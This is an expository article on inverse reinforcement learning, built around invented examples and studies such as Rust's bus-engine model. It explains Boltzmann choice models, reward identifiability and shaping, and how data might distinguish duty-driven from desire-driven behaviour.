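# Telling duty-driven from desire-driven behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

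## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what duty and desire mean here

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A researcher records the behaviour, assumes that it serves some goal, and searches for the goal that best explains it. People do many things that they owe to others, such as turning up for a shift or returning a borrowed ladder. The same record can therefore fit both a person who wanted to do the thing and a person who felt bound to do it, and these two people may behave differently once circumstances change.

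### The problem and its reverse

The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a goal and works out the behaviour. In an invented example, Paul is away for the summer, and his neighbour Ines has told him she will water his tomatoes. A *state* is the situation on a given evening, including whether the soil is dry and whether rain is on the way. Her *actions* are to water or to stay in. A *reward function* gives each state and action a number, and the theory assumes that she seeks a high total over time. Staying in on a dry evening might score 0 and watering −1, since watering takes her twenty minutes. If live tomatoes bring her 3 more in later rewards than dead ones would, the *value* of watering is 2, which is the −1 now plus the 3 later. A *policy* specifies what Ines does in every state, or how likely she is to take each action.

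A computer can calculate the policy from the reward function and the behaviour of the soil. In IRL, the researcher works in reverse and tries to infer the reward function from the policy or a sample of it.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed this reverse problem for machine learning. Two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to find out what reward a natural system pursues and to teach machines skills by demonstration. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace earlier work by econometricians, who had been inferring preferences from sequences of decisions since the 1980s. Some of the models are mathematically almost the same as those in later IRL work. The survey also describes how Ziebart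 and colleagues fitted a reward function to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008 and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing, and how by 2024 Barnes and colleagues were fitting 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps.

### What a choice rate measures

Working backwards requires an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour, which researchers call a behavioural model. The simplest one is that people always take the best action, and a single forgotten evening refutes it. The usual repair is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

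$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$, the "rationality parameter", sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agent chooses completely at random when $\beta$ is zero and gets closer to always choosing the best action as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The rule comes from mathematical psychology. *LESS is More* (2020) derives it from Luce's axiom of choice by also assuming that an option's desirability grows exponentially with its reward.

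Suppose Ines waters on 88 of 100 dry evenings. With two actions the rule reduces to one line:

$$\beta\,(Q_{\text{water}} - Q_{\text{stay}}) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, watering is worth about 2 more to her than staying in. If she watered half the time, the difference would be 0. No finite difference would fit a perfect record, because the rule produces certainty only when the difference is infinite, which is an odd conclusion to draw about someone who is merely reliable.

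The estimate of 2 is imprecise and depends on modelling choices. With a hundred evenings, the sampling margin is about 0.6 either way. The unit is arbitrary, since $\beta = 2$ with a difference of 1 predicts the same evenings. The exponential form is also a choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that a handful of axioms force the Boltzmann form on an agent, but the proof needs at least three actions. With two, any rule that favours the better action more as its lead grows satisfies the axiom that most constrains the policy's shape. If the noise followed a bell curve instead, the same 88% would give a difference of about 1.17, in different units. The Boltzmann rule also has a known quirk with near-identical options. If Ines gets a second watering can just like the first, and "water with the new can" counts as a separate action, the predicted share of dry evenings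 on which she stays in falls from 12% to about 6%, though nothing about her has changed.

Researchers use the Boltzmann rule anyway, with some justification. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examined how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong. Misspecification means using a model that omits or misdescribes something that causes the behaviour. They found that the assumption of perfect choice is highly sensitive to misspecification, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates at least a moderate amount. But a choice rate measures value, and to recover the reward the researcher must subtract the value of what the action leads to. That requires knowing how fast the soil dries and how much Ines cares about next week. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement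 Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even mild mistakes about either of these can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

More data will not always settle what the reward is, because several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. The crudest example, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions, is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good and so makes whatever Ines does optimal. The Boltzmann rule excludes that reward, since an indifferent Ines would water on only half the evenings, but it doesn't exclude many others. Watering might score 2 and staying in 0, as if she enjoyed the garden, or watering might score 0 and staying in −2, as if neglecting it bothered her. Both predict that she waters on 88% of evenings. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement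 learning* credits Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Theorists have since worked out exactly which rewards share a policy.

Even if the mathematics did pick out a single reward function, it would not show whether a reward stood for duty or desire. A reward of 2 for watering could represent pleasure or an obligation, and the number would be the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model travellers' choices, makes the general point that two methods may generate the same policy and yet give "reward" different meanings.

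### Copying Ines, or understanding her

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Suppose somebody wants a robot that waters tomatoes as well as Ines does. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm for this kind of task. It looks for a reward built from known features of the task and outputs a policy that performs close to the expert's, even though it may never recover the expert's own reward function. That is enough here, because the robot can water the tomatoes well without anyone knowing why Ines waters them.

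Now suppose the aim is to find out what Ines values, so that software can help her plan next summer. The software should find her another garden if the 88% reflects a love of gardening, but not if she gardened because she had told Paul she would. Skalse and Abate similarly say that inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's true intentions when the purpose is imitation, but must match them as faithfully as possible when the purpose is to understand the agent.

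An imitator can fail when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". The researchers trained one controller by an imitation method whose learned reward was tied to the original body and surroundings, and another from a reward they had designed to carry over to new conditions. Then they disabled two of the legs. The first controller failed completely, but with the second reward the ant developed a new, crawling gait. A copy of Ines's routine has a similar limit. It will keep watering after Paul has told her to stop worrying about it, but we can't tell from the routine whether Ines herself would.

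### Duty, desire and some lookalikes

In these cases, a *desire* is a motive that would remain if nobody had a claim on the agent. It can be unselfish, such as wanting Paul to come home to ripe tomatoes. A *duty*, or obligation, is a motive that comes from what the agent believes she owes. It ends when she has done what she owes, or when the person she owes releases her (a *waiver*).

The second definition concerns what moves Ines, so a duty that she has imagined (Paul was only joking about the tomatoes) counts as much as a real one. The definition fits best when the duty is owed to a particular person. If Ines thinks she ought to save water in a drought, it is hard to say who could release her from that duty, so one of the two ways for a duty to end is missing.

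The standard formalism represents both duty and desire in a single reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that human motivation does not reduce entirely to bare preferences or utilities, and that a better model would represent the reasons for which people act. But they don't offer a test for telling one kind of reason from another in a record of behaviour, and such a test has to begin by separating duty from what it resembles.

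Concern for another person's welfare is the motive most easily mistaken for duty. Either motive could lead Ines to spend an evening tending Paul's tomatoes. If Paul phones to say that she has done plenty and needn't continue, but that he would still love to find them alive, her duty ends. What is good for Paul hasn't changed, so if she was motivated by concern for him, she has the same reason to go out as before. Paul has to say that he still cares about the tomatoes, because if he said he no longer did, both motives would lapse and her staying in would reveal nothing.

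Fear of a penalty is another possible motive, since Paul might complain to the rest of the street or stop lending Ines his car. A waiver does not separate this fear from duty, because it normally removes the complaint along with the claim. Privacy is a better test. If Ines could skip an evening without anyone ever finding out, she would have no such penalty to fear, but she would still owe the watering. Guilt is harder to classify. She would feel it even if nobody knew, so it resembles a penalty she cannot avoid, yet she would hardly feel it unless she already thought she owed Paul something.

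Duty also differs from being unable to do otherwise, though people say "I had to" for both. Suppose one hose feeds both gardens and has no separate tap, so Ines cannot water her own beds without watering Paul's. The record would show her watering his tomatoes faithfully, though she had no choice about them. An analyst who does not know about the hose will still infer a reward for watering them; *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb constraints that the model leaves out. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) in which a mistake about a person's available options was, in some cases, catastrophic for the inference. A duty, by contrast, is something Ines can fail to do, and her 12 missed evenings are slight evidence that she was free to miss them.

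Some philosophers deny the contrast between duty and desire, arguing that a person who acts from duty simply wants to do her duty.

The usual treatment counts the 12 missed evenings as noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed $\beta$ amounts to assuming that departures from the better choice are uniform random error. That may be about right if the missed evenings are scattered over the summer. But suppose that all 12 came after Paul's phone call. The overall rate is still 88%, and a researcher whose states list only soil and weather still gets a difference of 2. If the researcher adds the call to the state description, the data show that Ines always went before the call and never went after it. Duty or fear of Paul's displeasure would explain that pattern, but love of gardening or concern for Paul would not. Knowing what she did on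 an evening when nobody could have found out could help distinguish duty from fear.

Few real records contain such a phone call, let alone a well-timed one. Without one, the first step is to ask what data would look different under the other motive.

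## Obligation to kin and the Sunday visit

Family makes the question harder, because people who feel they owe their parents something usually love them as well. In an invented example, Hanna has driven across town to see her father on 88% of Sundays for several years. By the Boltzmann rule, with $\beta$ set to 1, a visit is worth about 2 more to her than a Sunday at home. At least three accounts of her add up to that 2:

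- Enjoyment: she likes the afternoon with him (+2).
- Concern: she dislikes the trip (−1) but wants him to have company (+3).
- Duty: she dislikes the trip (−1) but thinks she owes him the visit (+3).

All of them predict 88%, so another ten years of ordinary Sundays would favour none of them.

The duty in the last account is what philosophers call a special obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines these as obligations that a person owes only to some people, such as relatives, friends and people she has made promises to. It classes them as agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them. Hanna's reason is to visit her father herself, not to bring about as many visits to fathers as she can, or even to make sure that somebody visits hers.

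### Two ways for an assistant to get Hanna wrong

Suppose an assistant program has learned from Hanna's calendar and now plans her week. It has a single utility function, so it assigns a visit to her father a value of 2. Then Hanna goes part-time and has Wednesday afternoons free. The program books a visit, because 2 is higher than both the 0 it assigns to an empty afternoon and the 1.5 Hanna would assign to a pottery class.

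If she enjoys her father's company, the Wednesday visit may be a good plan. If she goes out of duty, she owes him a visit on Sunday. Going on Wednesday doesn't fulfil that duty and still requires the trip, so its true value to her is −1, and the program has passed over a class she would have preferred by 2.5. If she goes out of concern for him, the value of a Wednesday visit falls somewhere in between. He might well like company that day, though perhaps less than on Sunday if he has seen her three days before.

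A designer who noticed this might overcorrect by telling the program to learn only what Hanna likes and to treat duty as noise. If duty is what moves her, that leaves a reward of −1 for each visit. The program would then keep her Sundays free of visits and perhaps draft a friendly excuse. A Boltzmann chooser facing −1 goes on 27% of Sundays, or about 14 visits a year, compared with the 46 Hanna makes now. She never asked to visit her father less, and by her own standards she would be failing him. The designer could instead keep the duty as a constraint on what the program may plan, separate from the reward.

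### Sending the sister, and letting her off

Two changes would distinguish the accounts. In the substitution test, Hanna's sister Ruth says she will spend Sunday with their father, so he will have company whether or not Hanna goes. In the waiver test, their father tells Hanna she needn't come, and means it, although he would still enjoy seeing her.

| What moves Hanna | Ordinary Sunday | Ruth goes instead | Her father releases her |
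|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (+2) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Concern (−1 and +3) | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| Duty (−1 and +3) | 88% | 88% | 27% |

Enjoyment remains a reason to visit in both tests, since neither makes the afternoon less pleasant. Ruth's visit provides the company that Hanna was concerned about, which removes the +3 and leaves only the trip, but it doesn't fulfil Hanna's own duty. The release ends that duty and, like Paul's phone call to Ines, leaves concern unchanged.

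The tests wouldn't need many Sundays. After a release, each Sunday that Hanna stays at home favours a visiting rate of 27% over one of 88% by about 6 to 1, and each visit favours 88% by about 3 to 1. A month with one visit and three absences therefore favours the lower rate by roughly 70 to 1.

Most people in Hanna's position probably have mixed motives, and the tests can still measure each one if their effects add. If concern and duty contribute 1.5 each and the trip still contributes −1, either test alone lowers the probability of a visit to 62%, and both together lower it to 27%. The drop in the log-odds of a visit under each test equals the size of the motive that the test removes.

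The table depends on several assumptions about this family. If the sisters owe their father one visit a week between them, Ruth's visit fulfils the duty, and Hanna's rate falls to 27% under both tests. The release still separates that duty from concern, but the substitution no longer does. If Hanna cares that her father sees *her*, Ruth is no substitute. Hanna would then keep visiting under both tests, as she would if she enjoyed the visits, and telling concern from enjoyment would require a Sunday on which her visit did nothing for him. A daughter who believes that no parent can cancel what a child owes would also keep visiting after the release. If Hanna feared her father's displeasure, her results would match the duty row, as they did for Ines when she feared Paul's.

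In real records, Ruth may visit because Hanna has said that she can't. The calendar would then show Hanna absent whenever Ruth is there, whatever Hanna's motive, so the test works only if Ruth's visits don't depend on whether Hanna can go. Many parents also say "don't trouble yourself" without releasing their children from the obligation to visit.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Even with plenty of data, a learner may not sort this out unaided. Steinhardt and Evans explain why in an essay on misspecification in IRL. Training rewards a model for predicting actions, and nobody observes the values behind those actions, so training corrects a mistake about values only when the mistake also makes the predictions worse.

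Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person just enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but minor errors about how the tasks lead to the goal can pull its accuracy below 99%. The wrong model is then more accurate, but it will keep predicting boring tasks even when a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

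A model that correctly attributes Hanna's visits to duty can still predict them less accurately than one that attributes them to enjoyment, if it misjudges when her father has released her. Suppose Hanna visits him out of duty, and he lets her off two of the 52 Sundays in a year. The enjoyment model predicts a visit every week and is right about 85.7% of the time. The correct duty model predicts that she will stay at home on the two released Sundays and is right about 87.5% of the time. Now suppose her father also says "only if you're not busy" on two other Sundays, and Hanna rightly doesn't take this as a release. If the duty model counts those remarks as releases, its expected accuracy falls to 84.6%, below that of the enjoyment model.

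Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that richer data would expose the difference. The way a student studies might show that she is aiming at an exam, and Hanna might often look at the clock. They reply with an analogy from language research, where models built on grammatical trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as little more than a chain of words. They claim only that something similar is plausible in IRL. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. This remedy fits Hanna well, and in her case it would mean concentrating on the released Sundays.

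A model may also be unable to represent the real cause. Steinhardt and Evans simulate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They fit one model that assumes Alice is rational apart from random noise, and another that also allows her to give too much weight to the present. After six days of waiting, the rational model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it on the final day, that model treats the whole episode as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began. The model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

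A learner that doesn't represent duty would treat a release in much the same way. Suppose Hanna's father permanently releases her from the duty to visit halfway through the year. She visits on 88% of Sundays before the release and 27% after, or 57% overall, and a learner whose states don't include the release will infer a utility difference of 0.3. That value implies she is nearly indifferent to seeing her father, which she was not in either half of the year.

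Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. They hold that this doesn't show that he values smoking, and that standard IRL would misjudge his values even with unlimited data from hypothetical scenarios. One could reply that Bob does value smoking but wishes he didn't. Hanna is an easier case if the release changes what she does. If guilt or habit keeps her driving over every week regardless, she is in Bob's position, and neither test will distinguish her from a daughter who enjoys the visits.

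### How onlookers read help given to relatives

Psychologists who study help within families face the same ambiguity. Madsen and colleagues (2007) had people hold an uncomfortable wall squat to earn money for a relative, with more money for a longer hold. People held it longer for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent or cousin. McManus, Mason and Young (2021), in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, count this among the signs of a sense of obligation to kin, but someone who simply cared more about a brother than a cousin would also hold the squat longer for the brother.

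Onlookers' judgements of such help are another possible source of evidence. Onlookers might treat dutiful help as weaker evidence of what the helper wants, and the Boltzmann rule implies that they should. Suppose an onlooker thinks Hanna is equally likely to like the trip (+1) or dislike it (−1). If she owes her father nothing, a single visit raises the probability that she likes it to 73%. If she feels a duty worth 3, she would nearly always go in either case, so a visit raises the probability only to 53%. A missed visit is more revealing when she feels this duty, because it lowers the probability to 13%, compared with 27% without the duty.

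McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, tested how people judge such helpers in five studies with American participants recruited online. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move her furniture in. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in and he helps only one. The table gives participants' average ratings of how morally good the helper was. For the last study, it includes only the half of the participants who read everyday stories like John's.

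| Study | Participants | Scale | Helped a stranger / a relative, nobody else in need | Helped a stranger over a relative / a relative over a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 1–7 | 6.27 / 6.07 | 4.91 / 5.35 |
| 2 | 193 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.02 | 3.07 / 3.38 |
| 3 | 304 | 1–5 | 4.24 / 4.14 (not significant) | 3.02 / 3.45 |
| 4 | 305 | 1–9 | 7.73 / 7.63 (not significant) | 5.80 / 6.35 |
| 5 | 192 | 1–7 | 6.22 / 6.05 (not significant) | 4.56 / 5.33 |

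When John had to choose, participants consistently thought better of him for choosing his cousin. The preference reversed when the helper was a professor choosing between students. When only one person needed help, participants gave John slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping his cousin, as discounting would predict. This difference was significant only in the first two studies, although McManus and colleagues report that it emerged when they pooled the results. The difference was clearer when John failed to help. In the fourth study he stayed in and played video games, and participants rated him 4.80 if he had ignored a stranger and 4.28 if he had ignored his cousin.

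In the 2020 studies, participants answered questions about obligation only after learning what the helper had done, so their impression of him could have influenced their answers. The 2021 paper by McManus, Mason and Young reversed the order in two experiments with 1,310 participants. In one story, Bella is sitting on a full subway train when a woman on crutches gets on. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how obliged Bella was to give up her seat, then learned that she had done so and rated her character. In the first experiment, they rated her obligation at 28 when the woman was a stranger and 45 when she was an estranged sister. They rated Bella's goodness at 83.9 for helping the stranger and 81.1 for helping the sister.

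These averages again look like discounting, which McManus and colleagues had predicted because an obligation makes it harder for an onlooker to tell whether a helper meant well. If that were the mechanism, participants who saw a larger difference in obligation should also have shown a larger difference in credit, but the correlations lay between −0.03 and 0.07 across the two experiments. The researchers concluded that discounting was perhaps the wrong way to think about the effect, though they add that having participants compare two separate stories may have hidden a link. When Bella had to choose between two injured women, participants who saw a larger difference in obligation did give more credit for helping the closer one, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.39.

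In their second experiment, participants rated Bella's obligation to a sister at 52 if the two were estranged and at 75 if they were like best friends. Bella would also enjoy her sister's company more if they were like best friends, so a learner that used "close relative" as a marker of duty would also pick up affection.

Ratings of moral goodness do not measure what people think the helper wanted. Participants could have thought John less admirable for helping his cousin because he did less beyond what was expected of him, while still believing that he was delighted to help. Loustau, McManus and colleagues (2023) therefore asked whether people infer different motives depending on the relationship between helper and recipient. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping*, the 2025 version of this work, reports four studies with 1,882 participants, who ascribed selfish motives more often, and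 selfless motives less often, to people who helped family than to those who helped strangers.

This is closer to discounting, but it would not help an assistant to understand Hanna. The onlookers gave less credit for helping relatives because they supposed that the helper got something out of it, which is a different explanation from duty. The same paper cites Lin-Healy and Small (2012), who found that people see donors as more selfishly motivated if the donors have lost a friend to the misfortune that the charity addresses. In *How inferred motives shape moral judgements*, a review of such research, Carlson, Bigman and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of self-interest can taint a helpful act. A learner trained on judgements like these might record Hanna's visits as serving a private want, and so go back to booking her Wednesdays.

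The American samples are a further limitation. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of research comparing the United States and India, reports that Americans tend to treat helping people close to them as a personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with a role. Americans also associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, but Indians associate high satisfaction with both. Someone may therefore both owe a visit and enjoy it. If enjoyment and duty each contributed 1 to Hanna's total of 2, releasing her from the duty would lower her visits only to 73%, and an observer who had attributed them all to duty would be wrong.

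## Obligation to an employer and the bus-engine records

An employee may do her work because she owes it to her employer, but she also earns a wage and could lose her job if she doesn't do it. Economists have a standard example of inferring a reward function from the decisions of a man whose job included choosing when to replace bus engines.

### Harold Zurcher's engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses the records of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The records cover 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with each bus's mileage every month and a list of its repairs. The fleet had 124 engine replacements in that time, at an average of about 216,000 miles and a range of roughly 82,000 to 387,000, so Zurcher can't have been following a fixed mileage limit. John Rust, who later co-wrote the 2026 survey with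 Rawat, fitted his model to 104 of the buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions.

The method is called *dynamic discrete choice*. The choice is discrete because there are only a few options, and dynamic because each choice affects later ones. Rust himself described it as solving an "inverse" problem, eleven years before Russell's paper. In the model, Zurcher chooses each month between keeping an engine and replacing it:

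$$u(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x) + \varepsilon_{\text{keep}} \qquad u(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0) + \varepsilon_{\text{replace}}$$

Here $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement and $c(x)$ is the monthly running cost, which rises with mileage. This cost covers maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus Zurcher's estimate of the business the company loses when a bus breaks down. $RC$ is the cost of a replacement, after which running costs fall back to $c(0)$. The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for things that Zurcher knew and Rust didn't, such as a driver's report that the bus was running well, or a full workshop.

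Rust chose a distribution for the $\varepsilon$ terms that makes the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule. In his model, an unexpected choice is a sensible decision based on information missing from the records, whereas IRL researchers often treat it as noise. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' model and the usual IRL model predict the same behaviour when their units match.

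The estimates explained something odd in the records. The newer buses' engines cost about 25% more to replace than those of the 1975 buses ($9,499 against $7,513), yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. According to the model, he thought that the newer buses' monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 for the older ones. (Rust's published coefficients actually multiply out to about $3.90 for the newer buses.)

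Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead or considered only the current month's costs. The forward-looking model fitted significantly better for the newer buses (p = 0.03), but the result for the 1975 buses fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in the data processing and got essentially the same p-values. But the result depends on Rust's assumption that running costs follow a simple curve. When Rust allowed more flexible curves, the short-sighted model fitted equally well. He rejected that model on background knowledge because it implied that running costs rise implausibly fast, by about $126 for every 5,000 miles on his coefficients for the newer buses.

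Statistical tests could not determine the shape of the cost curve either, so Rust asked Zurcher which of the implied replacement rates looked like his own. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles.

### Whose costs?

The company paid for the engines, the repairs and the lost business, so Rust recovered the company's costs as its employee, Zurcher, weighed them. Rust mentions Zurcher's own interests only in a footnote, where he remarks that Zurcher had good reason to decide rationally if he valued his job. Rust gives this as a reason to trust the model, but the reward function has no term for Zurcher's interest in keeping his job.

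Zurcher might have given weight to the company's costs because he felt he owed the company careful work, feared for his job, or took pride in a well-run fleet. Any of these motives would make him more sensitive to costs, but his choices show only how large that sensitivity is relative to the $\varepsilon$ terms. Rust removes the weight altogether when he converts the estimates into dollars, because he scales them so that the replacement cost matches the engine's actual price. The resulting $3.75 describes how Zurcher traded running costs against engine costs, and would be the same whether he acted from devotion or fear.

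Private motives can also enter the estimates as costs. Suppose Zurcher disliked the disruption of an engine change as much as a $1,000 expense. He would then have treated a new engine as costing $10,499, and Rust's figures for running costs would be about a tenth too low. If breakdowns brought angry calls to his desk, the estimates would include those calls as a running cost of old engines.

### The changes that leave every choice the same

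Even a researcher who ignored motives and asked only what each action costs would face a limit. In an invented example, Marta looks after the engines at a small depot, each of which is either fresh or worn. If she keeps an engine, it is worn the next month, and if she replaces it, she has a fresh one the next month. Each month she replaces 7.3% of fresh engines and 36.7% of worn ones.

Two accounts of Marta's behaviour fit these rates exactly. In the running-cost account, worn engines are expensive to run and a replacement always costs the same. In the waste account, worn engines cost the same to run as new ones, but she hates to scrap a good engine and hardly minds scrapping a worn one.

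| | Running-cost account | Waste account |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fresh engine | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a fresh engine | −4 | −2.2 |
| Keep a worn engine | −2 | 0 |
| Replace a worn engine | −4 | −0.2 |

The formula that turns one column into the other is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

where $r$ is the original reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $r'$ is the altered one, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight Marta gives to next month relative to this one, here 0.9. $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the researcher may choose these numbers freely. The table uses 18 for fresh and 20 for worn, so the reward for replacing a worn engine becomes −4 + 20 − 0.9 × 18 = −0.2.

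The altered reward adds $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$, whatever Marta does there, and subtracts the discounted $\Phi$ of the state she moves to. She gets that amount back when she arrives, so she gains nothing by moving to a state with a high $\Phi$. Every action's value in state $s$ rises by $\Phi(s)$, and her choices stay the same because the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences between values.

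Machine-learning researchers call such a change *shaping*. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed for the economists' models that two rewards produce the same choices only if they differ by a shaping term. Cao and colleagues proved the same for IRL with a Boltzmann chooser. The choices therefore leave one number per state undetermined. Rust divided mileage into 90 bands, so his model has 180 reward values (keep or replace in each band), but the records supply only 90 replacement rates. More records of the same kind from Zurcher would still leave 90 numbers undetermined.

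The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the discount factor and how engines wear, and that the agent plans correctly. If the planning may be faulty, even more reward functions fit the agent's behaviour.

The ambiguity matters when Marta's circumstances change. Suppose her supplier starts sending engines that are worn within a month, and she knows it. Replacing a worn engine then leads to the same state as keeping it, so only the immediate rewards affect her choice. In the running-cost account, the reward is −4 for replacing and −2 for keeping, which predicts that she will replace 12% of worn engines. In the waste account, the rewards are −0.2 and 0, which predicts 45%.

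Some predictions avoid this problem. If the depot had to pay a surcharge of 1 on each replacement, both columns would change by the same amount and still differ by the same shaping term, so both accounts would predict the same new rates. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that important classes of predictions are robust in this way.

### Setting one reward by assumption

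The usual fix is to choose an *anchor action* and assume its reward in every state. Suppose the analyst assumes that replacing an engine always costs Marta 4. Her replacement rates show that keeping is better than replacing by 2.54 for a fresh engine and by 0.54 for a worn one. The assumed cost then determines each state's overall value (−13.8 for fresh and −15.4 for worn). Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of keeping leaves rewards of 0 for a fresh engine and −2 for a worn one, which is the running-cost account. An analyst who assumed that keeping an engine always costs nothing would get the waste account from the same rates.

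Kang calls the anchor a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. Kang's description is adequate for summarising Marta's choices under the present supplier, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters for predicting what she will do under the new one, or for saying what she minds.

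Kang gives the bus study as an example of an anchor and describes the cost of a new engine as part of the model's specification, but Rust estimated that cost. The anchor comes from Rust's two assumptions that the cost is the same at every mileage and that running costs start from zero.

Some machine-learning methods, including the one Fu and colleagues used to produce the crawling "ant", are designed to learn the split between reward and shaping instead of assuming it. Kang shows that Fu and colleagues' method recovers the reward only under four conditions, including that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends on the state alone. The state-only condition suits duty badly, because a reward that represents a duty like Hanna's has to depend on what she does, unless the state includes a record of who did what.

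### Why the wage cancels out

The simplest shaping term has the same $\Phi$ in every state, so it adds the same constant to every reward. Suppose Marta's wage is worth 5 a month to her. Adding 5 to all four numbers in either column of the table corresponds to a $\Phi$ of 50 in both states, and she still replaces 7.3% of fresh engines and 36.7% of worn ones. Rust noted that in his own model, subtracting a constant from the utility of both options has no effect on the choice.

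The same holds for any motive that is equally strong whichever action Marta takes. She may come to the depot every morning out of loyalty to the owner, or for fear of being dismissed if she stays away. Neither motive makes replacing an engine more attractive than keeping it, so the engine records can't show why she does the job, and Zurcher's can't either. The records could show a fear of being dismissed for bad decisions about engines, because that fear depends on the action, but it would look like concern for the company's costs.

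Cao and colleagues prove that choices made under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this idea to several people who share a reward but act in different environments. If Marta also worked at a depot where engines wore out more slowly, her choices there could distinguish the running-cost account from the waste account. They still would not determine the constant, so they could not show why she works at either depot.

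### Quitting, unchecked months and new instructions

To learn about the constant, the researcher needs a choice that changes it, and quitting is the obvious one. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments and could stop at any time, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) used stopping as an anchor by setting its reward to zero. That is reasonable for a story, but less so for a job that someone feels obliged to keep. If Marta would feel guilty about leaving the owner short-handed, setting the reward for leaving to zero will count that guilt as a benefit of staying.

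Quitting also reveals only what the job is worth to Marta in total. A job offer can separate pay from the rest. If a rival depot offers her more money for the same work and she turns it down, something other than her wage is keeping her. It could be a duty to the owner, or she may just like her coworkers. The waiver test from Hanna's case would tell these apart, because if the owner gave her his blessing to leave while still hoping she would stay, the duty would end but she would like her coworkers as much as before.

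Why Marta does the job *well* is a different question, and her behaviour when nobody checks her work helps answer it. On the running-cost account, suppose half the weight she gives to the depot's costs comes from fear of being dismissed for bad decisions. If the owner permanently stops checking the engine records, all her rewards are halved. She will then replace 20% of fresh engines instead of 7.3%, and 41% of worn ones instead of 36.7%, so most of the change is in needless replacements. If the weight comes from duty or pride, her rates will stay the same.

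A change in the employer's instructions can show whether an employee acts from duty or from personal concern for the result. Suppose Marta has been replacing worn engines partly to spare passengers a breakdown, and the owner tells her to consider only the repair bills from now on. If she took the passengers into account because her job required it, she will replace fewer engines. If she cares about the passengers herself, the instruction gives her no reason to care less, and she may go on replacing engines whenever she can do so without being caught. Fear of dismissal would also make her comply, so her choices are most informative in the months after the new instruction when nobody checks them.

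Rust's data record mileages and repairs, but not job offers, inspections or changes of instruction. Even the price of a replacement engine had hardly varied, so he had to use the model to work out how Zurcher would respond to a different price.

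## Courtesy and the last apple

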